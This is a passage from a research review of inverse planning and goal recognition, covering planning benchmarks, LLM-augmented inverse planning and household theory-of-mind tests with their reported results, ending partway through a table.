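Each of the six also has a noisy version that chooses among actions by the Boltzmann rule. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, using 7,000 examples with known rewards, and then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They compared this with networks trained on optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, and with an exact planner that assumes nearly optimal behaviour. These are the average shares of the maximum reward:

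| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |

The learned planner had the best average overall, at 89.5%. But in the first row, an observer that ignored the biases still recovered 96% of the reward, and its score fell sharply only when the demonstrators were noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an observer that assumes optimal behaviour can identify the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually gets there, and going to that square and staying is nearly enough for a full score. The exact planner's lowest score without noise, 88%, was for the myopic agent, which may never detect the best square. A high score on this benchmark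 is therefore weak evidence that an observer has modelled the demonstrator's bias.

A system can predict an agent's behaviour well without correctly inferring what the agent wants. Shah and colleagues also trained a network to learn the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards and no initial assumption that the demonstrator was competent. It predicted what demonstrators would do after the walls moved better than any other method, with 63% to 73% accuracy, yet its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The network had learned a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows can happen. With an initial assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal, the inferred rewards earned 86%.

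A bias can make an agent's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its move doesn't show which one is. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. This only helps an observer who knows the agent is optimistic.

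Schwarzer and colleagues ran their reward-predicting network on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, where it came close to the maximum score for every kind of demonstrator. They gave it the demonstrator's full policy, which contains far more information than a single recording. The policy can show, for example, that an agent that walks past a small reward on its way to a large one would still go for the small reward from elsewhere in the grid.

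Their experiments with a simulated robot arm used recordings instead. In one, the arm circled around a point away from its goal, and the network's inferred rewards still led a new agent 93% of the way to the goal on average. But the network had learned from 1,280 tasks in which demonstrators went wrong in the same way and the true reward was known, so it could learn a fixed rule for converting the wrong position into the right one. People who watch the maze have no such training examples and must work out what kind of mistake would explain what they see.

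Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, studied agents that perform badly because they lack knowledge. Their grid has 20 by 20 squares and 20 portals, which agents can choose to enter to reach another square. Each demonstrator knows how to use some of the portals and walks as if the others did not exist. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a set amount. From these, it chooses the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline agent.

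Kim and colleagues compared this with a maximum-entropy method, which fits a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour probable. The score measures how far the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal under the inferred rewards, so zero is ideal. In the first case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, while in the second, each knew a single, different portal, so no demonstrator was good on its own.

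| | New method: 1 demonstrator | New method: 20 | Maximum entropy: 1 | Maximum entropy: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more portals | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, the maximum-entropy method hardly improved, because most demonstrators ignored any given portal and the method treated their common behaviour as a sign of what they valued. The new method could combine what each demonstrator knew, but the researchers had to specify how suboptimal a demonstrator might be, which they acknowledge is often unknown in practice. The method also had 100 recordings from each demonstrator, and all the demonstrators wanted the same thing. By contrast, someone watching a stranger struggle with a locked door usually sees only one example and doesn't know how good the stranger is at planning.

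## Goal recognition datasets from automated planning

Researchers in automated planning have tested goal recognition on thousands of problems, in settings that range from parcel delivery to computer break-ins. These problems are far more varied than a maze and a set of blocks, but the agents in them always succeed. The researchers mostly wanted to know how quickly and accurately an observer can identify the goal when many of the agent's actions are missing from the record.

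### Comparing the cost of plans

The cost-based methods described earlier rate a goal by how much the observed actions add to the cost of reaching it. They subtract the cost of the cheapest plan for each goal because nearby goals would otherwise look likely whatever the agent did. In an example from Meneguzzi and colleagues' 2024 paper, the shortest plan that includes the observed action takes four steps for the first goal and three for the second. Without that requirement, the shortest plan takes four steps for the first goal and one for the second, so the observed action adds no steps for the first goal and two for the second.

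In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed keeping only the goals for which the observed actions fit a cheapest plan. A single wasted step could then rule out every goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced this rule with probabilities. For each goal *g*, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *o* in order, and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost determines the likelihood:

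Δ(*g*) = *C*(*g* | *o*) − *C*(*g* | not *o*)

P(*o* | *g*) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ(*g*)))

The parameter β does the same job as α in the Boltzmann policy, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

Suppose an agent on a grid moves one square up. Goal M is straight above it, while L and R are above it to the left and right. The move is on a shortest path to all three, so an observer that considers only extra steps can't tell them apart. But an agent that wants M and doesn't start by going up has to step aside and come back, which takes two more steps. Δ is therefore −2 for M, and it is 0 for L and R. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 for M and 0.5 each for L and R. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, M now has a probability of 47% and the others 27% each.

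The method also tolerates detours. In another example, an agent wanders across a grid with six possible goals, and its path fits no optimal plan for any of them. After six moves, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C, so with β = 1 the likelihoods are 4% and 30%. The agent was heading for E, which became clearly the most likely goal only near the end.

Planning takes time, and with 20 candidate goals the observer has to solve 40 planning problems. In block stacking, Ramírez and Geffner found that a planner that guarantees the lowest-cost plan always included the true word among its top choices, but needed between 20 and 35 minutes per recognition problem on average. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found needed less than a minute, but the plan costs it gave were often wrong. It never ranked the true word first when given a tenth of the actions, and did so in 73% of cases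 when given all of them.

### Counting landmarks

Goal recognition can be made faster by using landmarks, the steps that every plan for a goal must include. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, find the landmarks of each candidate goal once and then check how many the agent has achieved, so they don't need to compute a full plan.

In one of their examples, an agent builds the word "red" from lettered blocks. At the start, D is on top of B, E is on top of A, and R is on the table. The agent takes six actions:

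1. Lift D off B.
2. Put D on the table.
3. Lift E off A.
4. Stack E on D.
5. Pick up R.
6. Stack R on E.

Another candidate is "bed", which also needs the first four actions, followed by lifting B and stacking it on E. After four actions, each word has four of its six landmarks. Picking up R gives "red" a fifth, which breaks the tie. If the record leaves out the last two actions, the observer cannot tell the words apart.

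The simplest version of the method chooses the goal with the highest proportion of its landmarks achieved. Pereira and colleagues also have a version that gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share, so picking up R would count for more than putting D on the table.

Landmark counting contains no model of the demonstrator. It ignores whether the agent took a sensible route, and a pointless action doesn't affect the count unless it happens to be a landmark for some goal. This makes the method fairly robust to stray actions, but it also discards evidence. For example, a planner-based observer can learn something about an agent's goal from seeing it walk past a nearby key, but this adds nothing to a landmark count.

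### The Pereira and Meneguzzi collection

Most recent work uses the *Goal and Plan Recognition Dataset*, which Ramon Fraga Pereira and Felipe Meneguzzi published in 2017. It covers 15 environments, which planning researchers call domains. Six are the same kinds that Ramírez and Geffner used: block stacking, a grid with locked cells, parcel logistics, a hacker attacking servers, a student moving around a campus, and someone preparing a meal. The other nine include lifts, satellites, ferries and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

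Each problem consists of a PDDL description of the environment, a starting state, a list of candidate goals, the hidden true goal and a record of actions. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) explains that the actions come from an optimal or suboptimal plan that achieves the hidden goal. The record contains 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the plan's actions. There are more problems at the levels below 100% because Pereira and Meneguzzi drew up to three random records from each plan, but a plan has only one complete record.

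Only four of the 15 domains originally had noisy versions, in which the record includes false actions. Meneguzzi and colleagues added noise to the other 11 in 2020. For their 2024 paper, they built a new benchmark from 12 domains, with 8,288 problems in four sets. Researchers can use it to separate the effect of a suboptimal agent from that of a faulty record.

### Detours do less harm than false records

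The table shows the average agreement ratio that Meneguzzi and colleagues measured in 2024, where 1 means an observer returned exactly the goals the evidence supports. Their own method uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to estimate the cost of a plan that fits the evidence without finding the plan.

| Plans and records | Cost comparison | Landmark counting | Linear programming |
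|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plans, accurate records | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Suboptimal plans, accurate records | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Optimal plans, false actions added | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Suboptimal plans, false actions added | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Suboptimal plans hardly affected any of the methods. Adding actions the agent never took to the record more than halved the score of cost comparison, because that method searches for a plan that includes every recorded action. Landmark counting's score fell much less. Linear programming did best, but it had the advantage of being set to allow for the possibility that about a fifth of the record was false.

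The scores behind these averages differ widely between domains. On complete noisy records of suboptimal plans, cost comparison scored 1.00 in the lift domain and 0.00 in logistics. Its run times in logistics were only about 0.06 seconds, which suggests that the planner stopped early because no plan could include the false action. If so, the method failed to find any goal that fitted the record, rather than choosing the wrong one.

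Without noise, which of the two older methods did better depended on how much of the plan was recorded. When the record contained 10% of an optimal plan, cost comparison scored 0.71 and landmark counting scored 0.37, because a short record often contains no landmark that distinguishes between the goals. When the record contained the full plan, landmark counting scored slightly higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.89.

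The results show that moderate detours are easy to handle if the observer can compute or estimate plan costs and the record is accurate. They don't show that goal recognition copes well with bad planning. The suboptimal plans came from weighted A\*, so they contain no failures and few false starts, and the scoring accepts more goals when the demonstrator is less efficient.

### One plan per goal

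*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) criticises the datasets for a different reason. All of them come from planning programs that use similar kinds of search. An observer may do well on them because it suits the plans these programs tend to produce, although a different agent could reach the same goal another way.

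They therefore used a planner that returns several plans for a goal, generated five per problem, and measured how often landmark counting identified the goal. In one example, an agent builds the word "draw" in five different ways, and the record includes half of its actions. Landmark counting identified the goal in one of the five cases.

Precision was measured across the dataset using different thresholds for how many of the five records the observer had to get right before the goal counted as recognised.

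| Share of actions shown | At least one of five right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues take the drop at low observability as evidence of planner bias, but the five records each come from a different plan and are each missing a different random set of actions. A record that omits the decisive action is hard whichever planner produced it. When nothing is missing and only the plans differ, the score barely falls. A fair control would be to draw five random records from a single plan and check whether the results vary as much.

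Their comparison with the old data is also weak. They report 85% accuracy on the old data at 10% observability, but accuracy on the new data ranges from 76% to 89% depending on how many of the five records must be right. Using several plans per goal is still a good suggestion, but it would be more useful with plans from agents that make mistakes, since the new plans, like the old ones, all reach their goals.

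### Why these methods break on irreversible failure

The field defines goal recognition in a way that excludes failed demonstrations. In Pereira and colleagues' definition, every observed action is part of a valid plan that reaches the hidden goal. Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent pursuing a goal has zero probability of following any sequence of actions that is not a plan for that goal. Under this assumption, if an agent never reaches its goal, its behaviour has zero probability given that goal.

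In the earlier example, an agent uses its only key on the red gem's first door, when it needed that key to open a storeroom with two more. If the record specifies which key was used, no plan for the red gem can include this action. The cost of a plan that fits the observations is then infinite, so their likelihood given the red gem is zero, and later evidence cannot make the red gem a possible goal again.

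The result is different if the record shows only that the agent unlocked the door. These methods allow for missing actions, so the observer can suppose that the agent had already visited the storeroom and fetched the other keys. Red then remains possible, and the observer may well name the right gem. But it has mistaken a failure for an incomplete record of a success, and it would tell an assistant that no help is needed.

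Goal recognition methods based on linear programming also rely on the agent succeeding. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that an observer can safely discard any goal whose estimated cost is infinite, but this holds only if the agent succeeds. In 2020, they proved that a version of their method always returns the true goal when it has the complete record of the agent's actions. The proof assumes that those actions achieve the goal.

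Landmark counting should do better here. Every successful plan for the red gem opens that first door, so opening it counts as evidence for red, and the simple count doesn't check whether the agent can still finish the plan. The method happens to do better because it ignores how agents plan, so it would give red the same credit whether people often or rarely make that mistake.

None of these datasets tests that prediction. Sokoban would be a good place to start, because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A designer could run a bounded planner on the existing problems and keep the runs in which it gets stuck.

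### Language models without training examples

The block-stacking scores of GPT-5.4 and the other language models in the previous section come from a May 2026 study, in which Gusmão and colleagues used problems from the Pereira and Meneguzzi collection. The test was *zero-shot*, which means that the models received instructions but no worked examples. It also covered three other domains:

- Campus has two candidate goals and short plans, and serves as a check that an observer can do the task at all.
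- Driverlog is about drivers, trucks and packages, with about seven candidate goals and plans of 22 actions on average.
- Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven candidate goals, but its plans average 52 actions and involve many objects that depend on one another.

There were 429 problems at each level of partial observability and 163 with complete records. More than half came from block stacking, which therefore dominates the averages.

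The prompt described the model as an expert in goal recognition and gave it the PDDL rules, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions in order. The model had to score every goal from 0 to 1, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for first place, and only then explain its reasoning. The prompt allowed no other text.

The table shows how often the returned set included the true goal, and the precision at the two extremes.

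| Observer | 10% shown | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.5% | 96.9% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% | 3% | 24% |

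GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as landmark counting when given the whole plan. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time of the test, did considerably worse. Its main weakness was long plans. Given whole plans, it found the goal in 96% of the Driverlog problems but only 54% of the dock-robot problems, where GPT-OSS and landmark counting both reached 93%.

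When given a tenth of the actions, all three GPT models appear to match or beat landmark counting, but mostly because they returned more goals. They listed between four and five on average, compared with 1.3 for landmark counting. The most extreme case is Campus, where GPT-4o scored 100% with a tenth of the actions by returning an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals.

Picking one goal at random would give a precision of about 10% across all the problems, so GPT-5.4's 15% and GPT-4o's 16% are not much better than guessing. In the dock-robot problems, GPT-5.4's precision was 9%, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing.

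Qwen's scores are hard to interpret as a measure of goal inference. In the Campus domain, it identified the correct goal every time when given 70% of the actions, but never when given all of them. It often returned an empty answer or did not follow the required format, and these failures probably explain most of the variation in its scores.

### Did the models ignore the evidence?

In the view of Gusmão and colleagues, the results arise because GPT-4o relies on prior knowledge of a domain and fails to update as it is given more actions, while GPT-OSS does update. They describe GPT-4o's accuracy as flat, but it falls by 12 points between 10% and 30% observability and then slowly recovers. GPT-5.4 shows a similar dip.

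The dip occurred because GPT-5.4 went from returning 4.6 goals to 2.0 between those two levels, so its answers had fewer chances to include the true one. Its precision rose from 15% to 22%. GPT-4o also returned fewer goals as it saw more of each record, and its precision doubled between the shortest and the complete records. It lost the true goal less often than it would have by shortening its lists at random, so it made some use of the evidence, though very little for a model that had the whole plan. The researchers instead attribute its gain in precision entirely to the shorter lists.

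It is also unclear what prior knowledge could contribute in block stacking. The candidate goals are words such as "cut", "mow" and "cash", and knowing how blocks work gives no reason to expect one word over another.

The order of scores and reasoning in the answer matters more. Gusmão and colleagues deliberately asked for scores first, so that a model's written reasoning could not change them. This affected the models very unequally. GPT-OSS wrote far more than the answer required, so it must have done most of its reasoning before it gave any scores. GPT-4o produced about 900 tokens, roughly enough for the answer alone, so it had to score each goal before working out where the blocks were.

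GPT-5.4 used only about 300 tokens more than GPT-4o, so it probably did little reasoning in advance either. But long reasoning is not enough on its own, since Qwen used the most tokens and did worst. The researchers recommend having the models reason before they answer, which would be the most direct check of their explanation.

The prompt also described the record as a list of the agent's actions, without mentioning that some might be missing. A record with gaps can look impossible, for example when the agent picks up a second block without putting down the first. GPT-OSS gave all 21 goals the same score for one such record because the actions broke the rules. Qwen declared another sequence invalid and stopped. GPT-5.4 sometimes worked around the problem and found the right goal. This doesn't affect landmark counting, which never checks whether one recorded action can follow another.

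However, missing actions can't explain the errors on complete records. In one such record, the agent stacks U on T and then C on U, which spells "cut". GPT-5.4 identified this word but chose "curt", reasoning that the agent might be partway through a taller tower. The model had not been told that the record was complete, so it was reasonable to consider that the agent might continue. But an agent aiming for "curt" would have put R on T first. With U there instead, it would need to take the tower apart. The model failed at inverse planning because it matched the letters to a longer word without accounting for how an agent aiming for that word would have begun.

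The size of these effects is uncertain because Gusmão and colleagues ran each problem once per model. They noticed that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal on the list, but did not shuffle the order to measure this, and they left renaming the objects to later work. The scores cover only a few models under one prompt, and stronger models have come out since, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Anyone repeating the test could let every model reason first, tell it that the record may have gaps, and add plans that fail.

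## Short written scenarios

The planning datasets record behaviour as lists of formal actions, so a language model may give a wrong answer only because it lost track of where a block is. Short written scenarios describe the agent's situation and actions in ordinary English, which leaves less to keep track of. They can also include details that are hard to show on a grid, such as that the agent is ill or, with one extra sentence, that it has a companion. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests leave out social context, even for things people often do together, such as going to get food.

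The disadvantage of written scenarios is that the writer does part of the observer's work by choosing which facts to mention, since readers reasonably assume that those facts matter. The choice of verb can also give the answer away. "She tries to open the cabinet" states her intention, while "her hands bump into the cabinet" leaves the reader to infer it.

Written scenarios also tend to leave out details of movement. In the food-truck animations by Baker and colleagues, the student pauses for one frame when he first sees the far parking spot. If the recording stops there and a truck is parked in the spot, viewers treat the pause as weak evidence that he was hoping for a different truck. A written version would probably omit the pause, and mentioning it would make it seem more important than it is.

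### The closed restaurant

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, by Rebekah Gelpí, Eric Xue and William Cunningham, turns the food-truck experiments into a written task. An agent can have lunch at a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant. The restaurants are almost always open, but the agent can't be sure one is open until it reaches a room where it can see it.

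At the start, the agent sees that the Chinese restaurant is open. It walks to a second room, where it sees that the Mexican one is open too, and then to a third, where it finds that the Japanese one is closed. It then turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant.

This is a failed demonstration, because the student never gets the Japanese food he set out for. Unlike the agent that wastes its key in the maze, he planned well but was missing a fact. His detour looks foolish only if the observer ignores what he knew. Baker and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters to the inference by testing a model in which the agent always knows the true situation. That model's estimates of what the student wanted correlated at 0.72 with people's judgments, compared with 0.91 for the full model. Its estimates of what he believed did not correlate with people's judgments.

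The agent's path suggests that it prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it had liked Chinese food best, it would have eaten it straight away, and if it had liked Mexican food best, it would not have turned back from an open Mexican restaurant. When the Japanese restaurant turned out to be closed, the agent chose Chinese over Mexican.

If the Japanese restaurant is open and the agent takes the same steps, the observer should reach a different conclusion, because an agent that liked Japanese food best would have gone in. This agent may have weak preferences or be choosing at random. The study's optimal reference model assumes that an agent moves to a random room 1% of the time. Under this model, an agent with the ranking above turns back about 99% of the time if the Japanese restaurant is closed, but at most 1% of the time if it is open. An observer that simply names the restaurant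 where the agent ate will give the same answer in both cases.

### How LLM-augmented inverse planning works

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham used this task to test *LLM-augmented inverse planning* (LAIP), which combines a large language model (LLM) with Bayes' rule.

1. The language model reads about the situation and proposes hypotheses about what the agent wants. In the first study, GPT-4o proposed 20, including "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" and "chooses at random". The model can also give each hypothesis a prior probability, but in the main results they all start at 5%.
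2. Before each move, the model receives the agent's location, the restaurants visible from there, whether they are open, and the rooms the agent can enter next. For each hypothesis in turn, it estimates how likely an agent with those preferences would be to make each possible move.
3. After the agent moves, ordinary code uses these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. The results become the prior for the next move.

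In this procedure, the language model only predicts what an agent with given preferences would do. Nobody asks it directly what the agent wants. The drawback is the number of requests, since 20 hypotheses and four moves require 80.

The first study compared LAIP with other ways of using GPT-4o and ran each ten times on both versions of the task. Two of the others, ReAct and Reflexion, are existing methods that have a model reason or review its answers in several rounds. The table shows the final probability of the right ranking when the Japanese restaurant was closed, and the final probability of three hypotheses about weak or random preferences when it was open.

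| Observer | Closed: right ranking | Open: weak or random preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 5% | 15% |
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| One prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Plain prompt | 1.2% | 12.6% |

With the plain prompt, the correct ranking became less likely than it was at the start. Its probability was slightly higher when the Japanese restaurant was open (1.9%) than when it was closed, though it should have been lower. With LAIP, the probability of the same ranking correctly fell to 0.3% when the restaurant was open. ReAct and Reflexion judged the agent by where it ended up and became more confident that it preferred Chinese food.

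The 48.4% figure is hard to interpret on its own because Bayes' rule requires mutually exclusive hypotheses. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid overlap as far as possible, but its list included both an agent that isn't picky and one that chooses between Chinese and Japanese food depending on its plans after lunch, and the same agent could fit both descriptions. Overlapping hypotheses split the probability between them, so a good observer may look less certain than it should.

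### Ten paths and seven models

In the second study, every observer received the same hypotheses, so the researchers could compare the answers with those of the optimal model. They ran each of seven language models five times on each of ten paths. The table shows the correlation with the optimal model's probabilities. In the second column, the language model also calculates the posterior. In the third, it carries out the whole LAIP procedure in response to a single prompt.

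| Language model | LAIP | LAIP, model calculates posterior | LAIP in one prompt | "Think step by step" | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
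| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

LAIP, a simple change in procedure, greatly improved the language models' answers. With LAIP, the answers correlated significantly with the optimal model's for all seven language models, while the answers in the last two columns did not for any of them.

The ten paths provide weaker evidence about failed behaviour, because only one shows an agent turning back from a closed restaurant. In most of the others, the agent heads for an open restaurant, sometimes after seeing that another is closed. A correlation across all ten paths could be high even if the observer interpreted the failed one badly. The optimal model also assumes an almost perfect agent, so an observer that expected people to make more mistakes would score lower.

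Gelpí and colleagues did not test people on the restaurant task. They argue that LAIP's answers probably match human intuition, because a similar optimal model matched people's judgments in the food-truck experiments. This is plausible but would be easy to check. Anyone who repeats the study should also rewrite the layout, because the room numbers in the published prompt do not match those in the list of paths. For example, the third room contains the Chinese restaurant in the prompt, but in the list it is the room where the agent first sees the Japanese restaurant.

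### Meals that reveal little

A third study uses a more everyday scenario. Carol has to book a restaurant for a surprise birthday party and tries to work out from four meals what her colleague Alice likes. Gemma 2 played Alice, and LAIP with GPT-4o played Carol.

Alice eats her first meal at the food court at work and her second in a part of town with many kinds of restaurant. Her third is in a small town with little except fast food, coffee and doughnuts. At the fourth, she is ill and needs something plain. The Thai meal is the only one where she chooses a food she really likes.

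LAIP gave a total probability of 37% to Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences, while a plain prompt gave them less than 5%. The plain prompt gave 62% to three hypotheses about comfort food, cheap filling meals and simple home cooking, which reflected what Alice had settled for rather than what she liked.

LAIP avoids this error by weighting each hypothesis by how likely it makes Alice's choice. In the small town, Alice would probably eat fast food whatever her favourite cuisine was, so all the hypotheses make that meal about equally likely and the posterior hardly changes. An assistant needs to make the same kind of inference when someone picks the only option available.

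The open-ended version has a weakness, though, because it can treat Alice's action partly as evidence of things she did not do. Before each meal, GPT-4o proposes six things Alice might do. What she does may not match any of them exactly, so LAIP compares the wording of her action with all six and gives more weight to closer matches. According to the published formula, these weights are proportional to the exponential of a similarity score. If one proposal matches perfectly, with a score of 1, and the others score 0, the matching one gets only 35% of the weight and each of the other five gets 13%.

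This may be why Indian food, which Alice never ate, ended up at 18.5%, almost level with Thai at 18.9%. Mexican food was at 14.5%. The study also covers only one fictional person and four meals, so it is better seen as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of how well it works.

### Would current models need this help?

All the language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated the restaurant task with reasoning models such as o3. This gap matters because LAIP mainly makes a model consider each hypothesis separately, which a reasoning model might do without being told.

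Results from similar tasks suggest that the 2024 scores are out of date. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested beliefs rather than goals, by asking models where a woman thinks an object is when it is really somewhere else. GPT-5 gave the right container a probability of almost 100% in every condition, while GPT-4o mini gave it 12% to 35%. On the original food-truck pictures, o3 came closer than GPT-4o to people's judgments of what the student wanted, but not nearly as close as the hybrid system LIRAS. A written version of the task would show whether misreading the pictures caused this gap.

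### A language model that only translates

The language model has a much smaller role in an earlier hybrid. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, a contestant called Alice wants a gold, silver or bronze trophy, and some trophies are behind locked doors. A short text explains where the trophies are, how the keys work and what Alice has done so far.

GPT-3.5 turns the text into code but does not infer what Alice wants. It writes the rules in PDDL and lists the conditions that the map must meet. A program then creates a suitable map, finds the optimal route to each trophy and calculates the posterior with a Boltzmann policy. The prior favours trophies that are easier to reach.

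The researchers compared the models' answers on 18 scenarios with ratings from 46 people. NIPE, which uses GPT-3.5 as a translator, gave answers that correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the goals themselves, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.10. GPT-3.5 could therefore translate well enough for NIPE to match people's ratings closely, even though it was very poor at judging goals itself.

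In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver one three steps south, and the bronze one five steps south. Alice walks four steps south. People and NIPE inferred that she wanted the bronze trophy, because she had already passed the silver one. Both language models favoured silver, possibly because it was close to her.

In another set of scenarios, an unusual rule means that a key opens only doors of a different colour. When Alice picked up a yellow key, GPT-4 concluded that she could open the yellow door, although the text explicitly ruled this out. Its answers to these scenarios barely correlated with people's, and GPT-3.5's correlated negatively. The newer o3 handled a similar rule well in the later maze experiments.

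None of these scenarios tests how an observer interprets mistakes. Some rule out one kind of mistake by telling the observer to assume that players will use every key they pick up. The researchers acknowledge that a language model might favour the gold trophy because people usually value gold more than silver. Swapping the trophies' positions would show how much this affects the answers.

### Which part does the inferring?

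A hybrid's score belongs to the whole system, so it says little about the language model unless one knows what the model contributed.

| System | Hypotheses | Probability of each action | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPE | Listed in the text | Planner | Bayes' rule |
| LAIP | Language model | Language model | Bayes' rule |
| Language model alone | Given or proposed by the model | No separate estimate | Language model |

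In NIPE, the planner contains all the information about how people pursue goals. The correlation of 0.93 is evidence that GPT-3.5 can translate short texts into code and that people's judgments resemble those of a Boltzmann observer when Alice acts sensibly. In LAIP, the language model has to predict that someone who wants Japanese food will walk past a Chinese restaurant and will turn back if the Japanese one is closed. Besides such predictions, which are a large part of the task, inferring a goal takes only arithmetic.

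The results suggest that arithmetic was not GPT-4o's main problem. It did slightly better when it calculated the posterior itself than when code did, and its correlation was still 0.80 when it carried out the whole procedure in response to one prompt. The correlation fell to 0.26 when the prompt only told it to think step by step. GPT-4o could make the necessary comparisons, but needed specific instructions to do so. Gemma 2, however, needed code to do the arithmetic. Its correlation was 0.68 with code and about zero when it did the calculation itself.

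*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with the action probabilities too. It uses two stories with the same logical structure. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a basket about 50 steps away; in the other, between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90.

An observer with a general understanding of preferences and costs should give matching answers for the two stories. GPT-4o's predictions of the character's actions correlated at only 0.48 between them. Its inferences about what the character liked correlated at 0.18, and those about beliefs at 0.78. These inferences were often inconsistent with its predictions of how the character would act. This supports LAIP's approach of calculating preferences from predicted actions, but those predictions can still change with the story.

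Later hybrids rely even more on the language model. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), it selects which mental states to include, such as goals and beliefs, and how many earlier events to consider. The system adds a mental state if the gain in certainty outweighs a small penalty for complexity. With GPT-4o, it averaged 81% on five theory-of-mind benchmarks, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the final version also outperformed large reasoning models.

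A rule that rewards certainty could lead a system to settle on the wrong answer when behaviour is ambiguous, because the system adjusts its assumptions until it is confident. If the agent turns back from an open Japanese restaurant, for example, a good observer should remain unsure what it prefers. Zhang and colleagues also note that the language model's probability estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

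*Who Knows What* (2026) describes a method for training a language model to infer mental states in a single pass instead of in separate steps. The training signal is a planner's estimates of how likely each action is, so the model would probably also learn the planner's assumptions about mistakes.

The source of the action probabilities matters most for flawed behaviour. NIPE's Boltzmann planner would misinterpret the wasted key in the maze. LAIP could interpret it correctly, but only if the language model predicted that people would use a key too soon, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested overestimated how rational people are.

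## Household tests

Household tests use longer and more ordinary behaviour than stories about restaurants or trophies. A simulated person moves around a flat, opening cupboards and appliances, and the observer has to work out what the person is looking for. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, built from 134 videos averaging 36 actions each. An accompanying text lists the contents of the flat and describes what the person does. Half of the 600 questions are about what the person believes and half what they want. Each question has two possible answers, and the observer may get the video, the text or both.

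In one item, Mary is in a flat whose kitchen has eight cabinets. The first contains a bag of chips, and there are condiment bottles in the microwave and in a bedroom cabinet. Mary walks into the kitchen and opens and closes the second and fourth cabinets, the dishwasher, the sixth and seventh cabinets, and finally the first cabinet. The observer has to say whether she has been trying to get a bag of chips or a condiment bottle. The right answer is the condiment bottle, because she has just seen the chips and left them there.

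### Four kinds of goal question

There are 75 questions of each kind. Mary's item belongs to the third.

| Kind | Example | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
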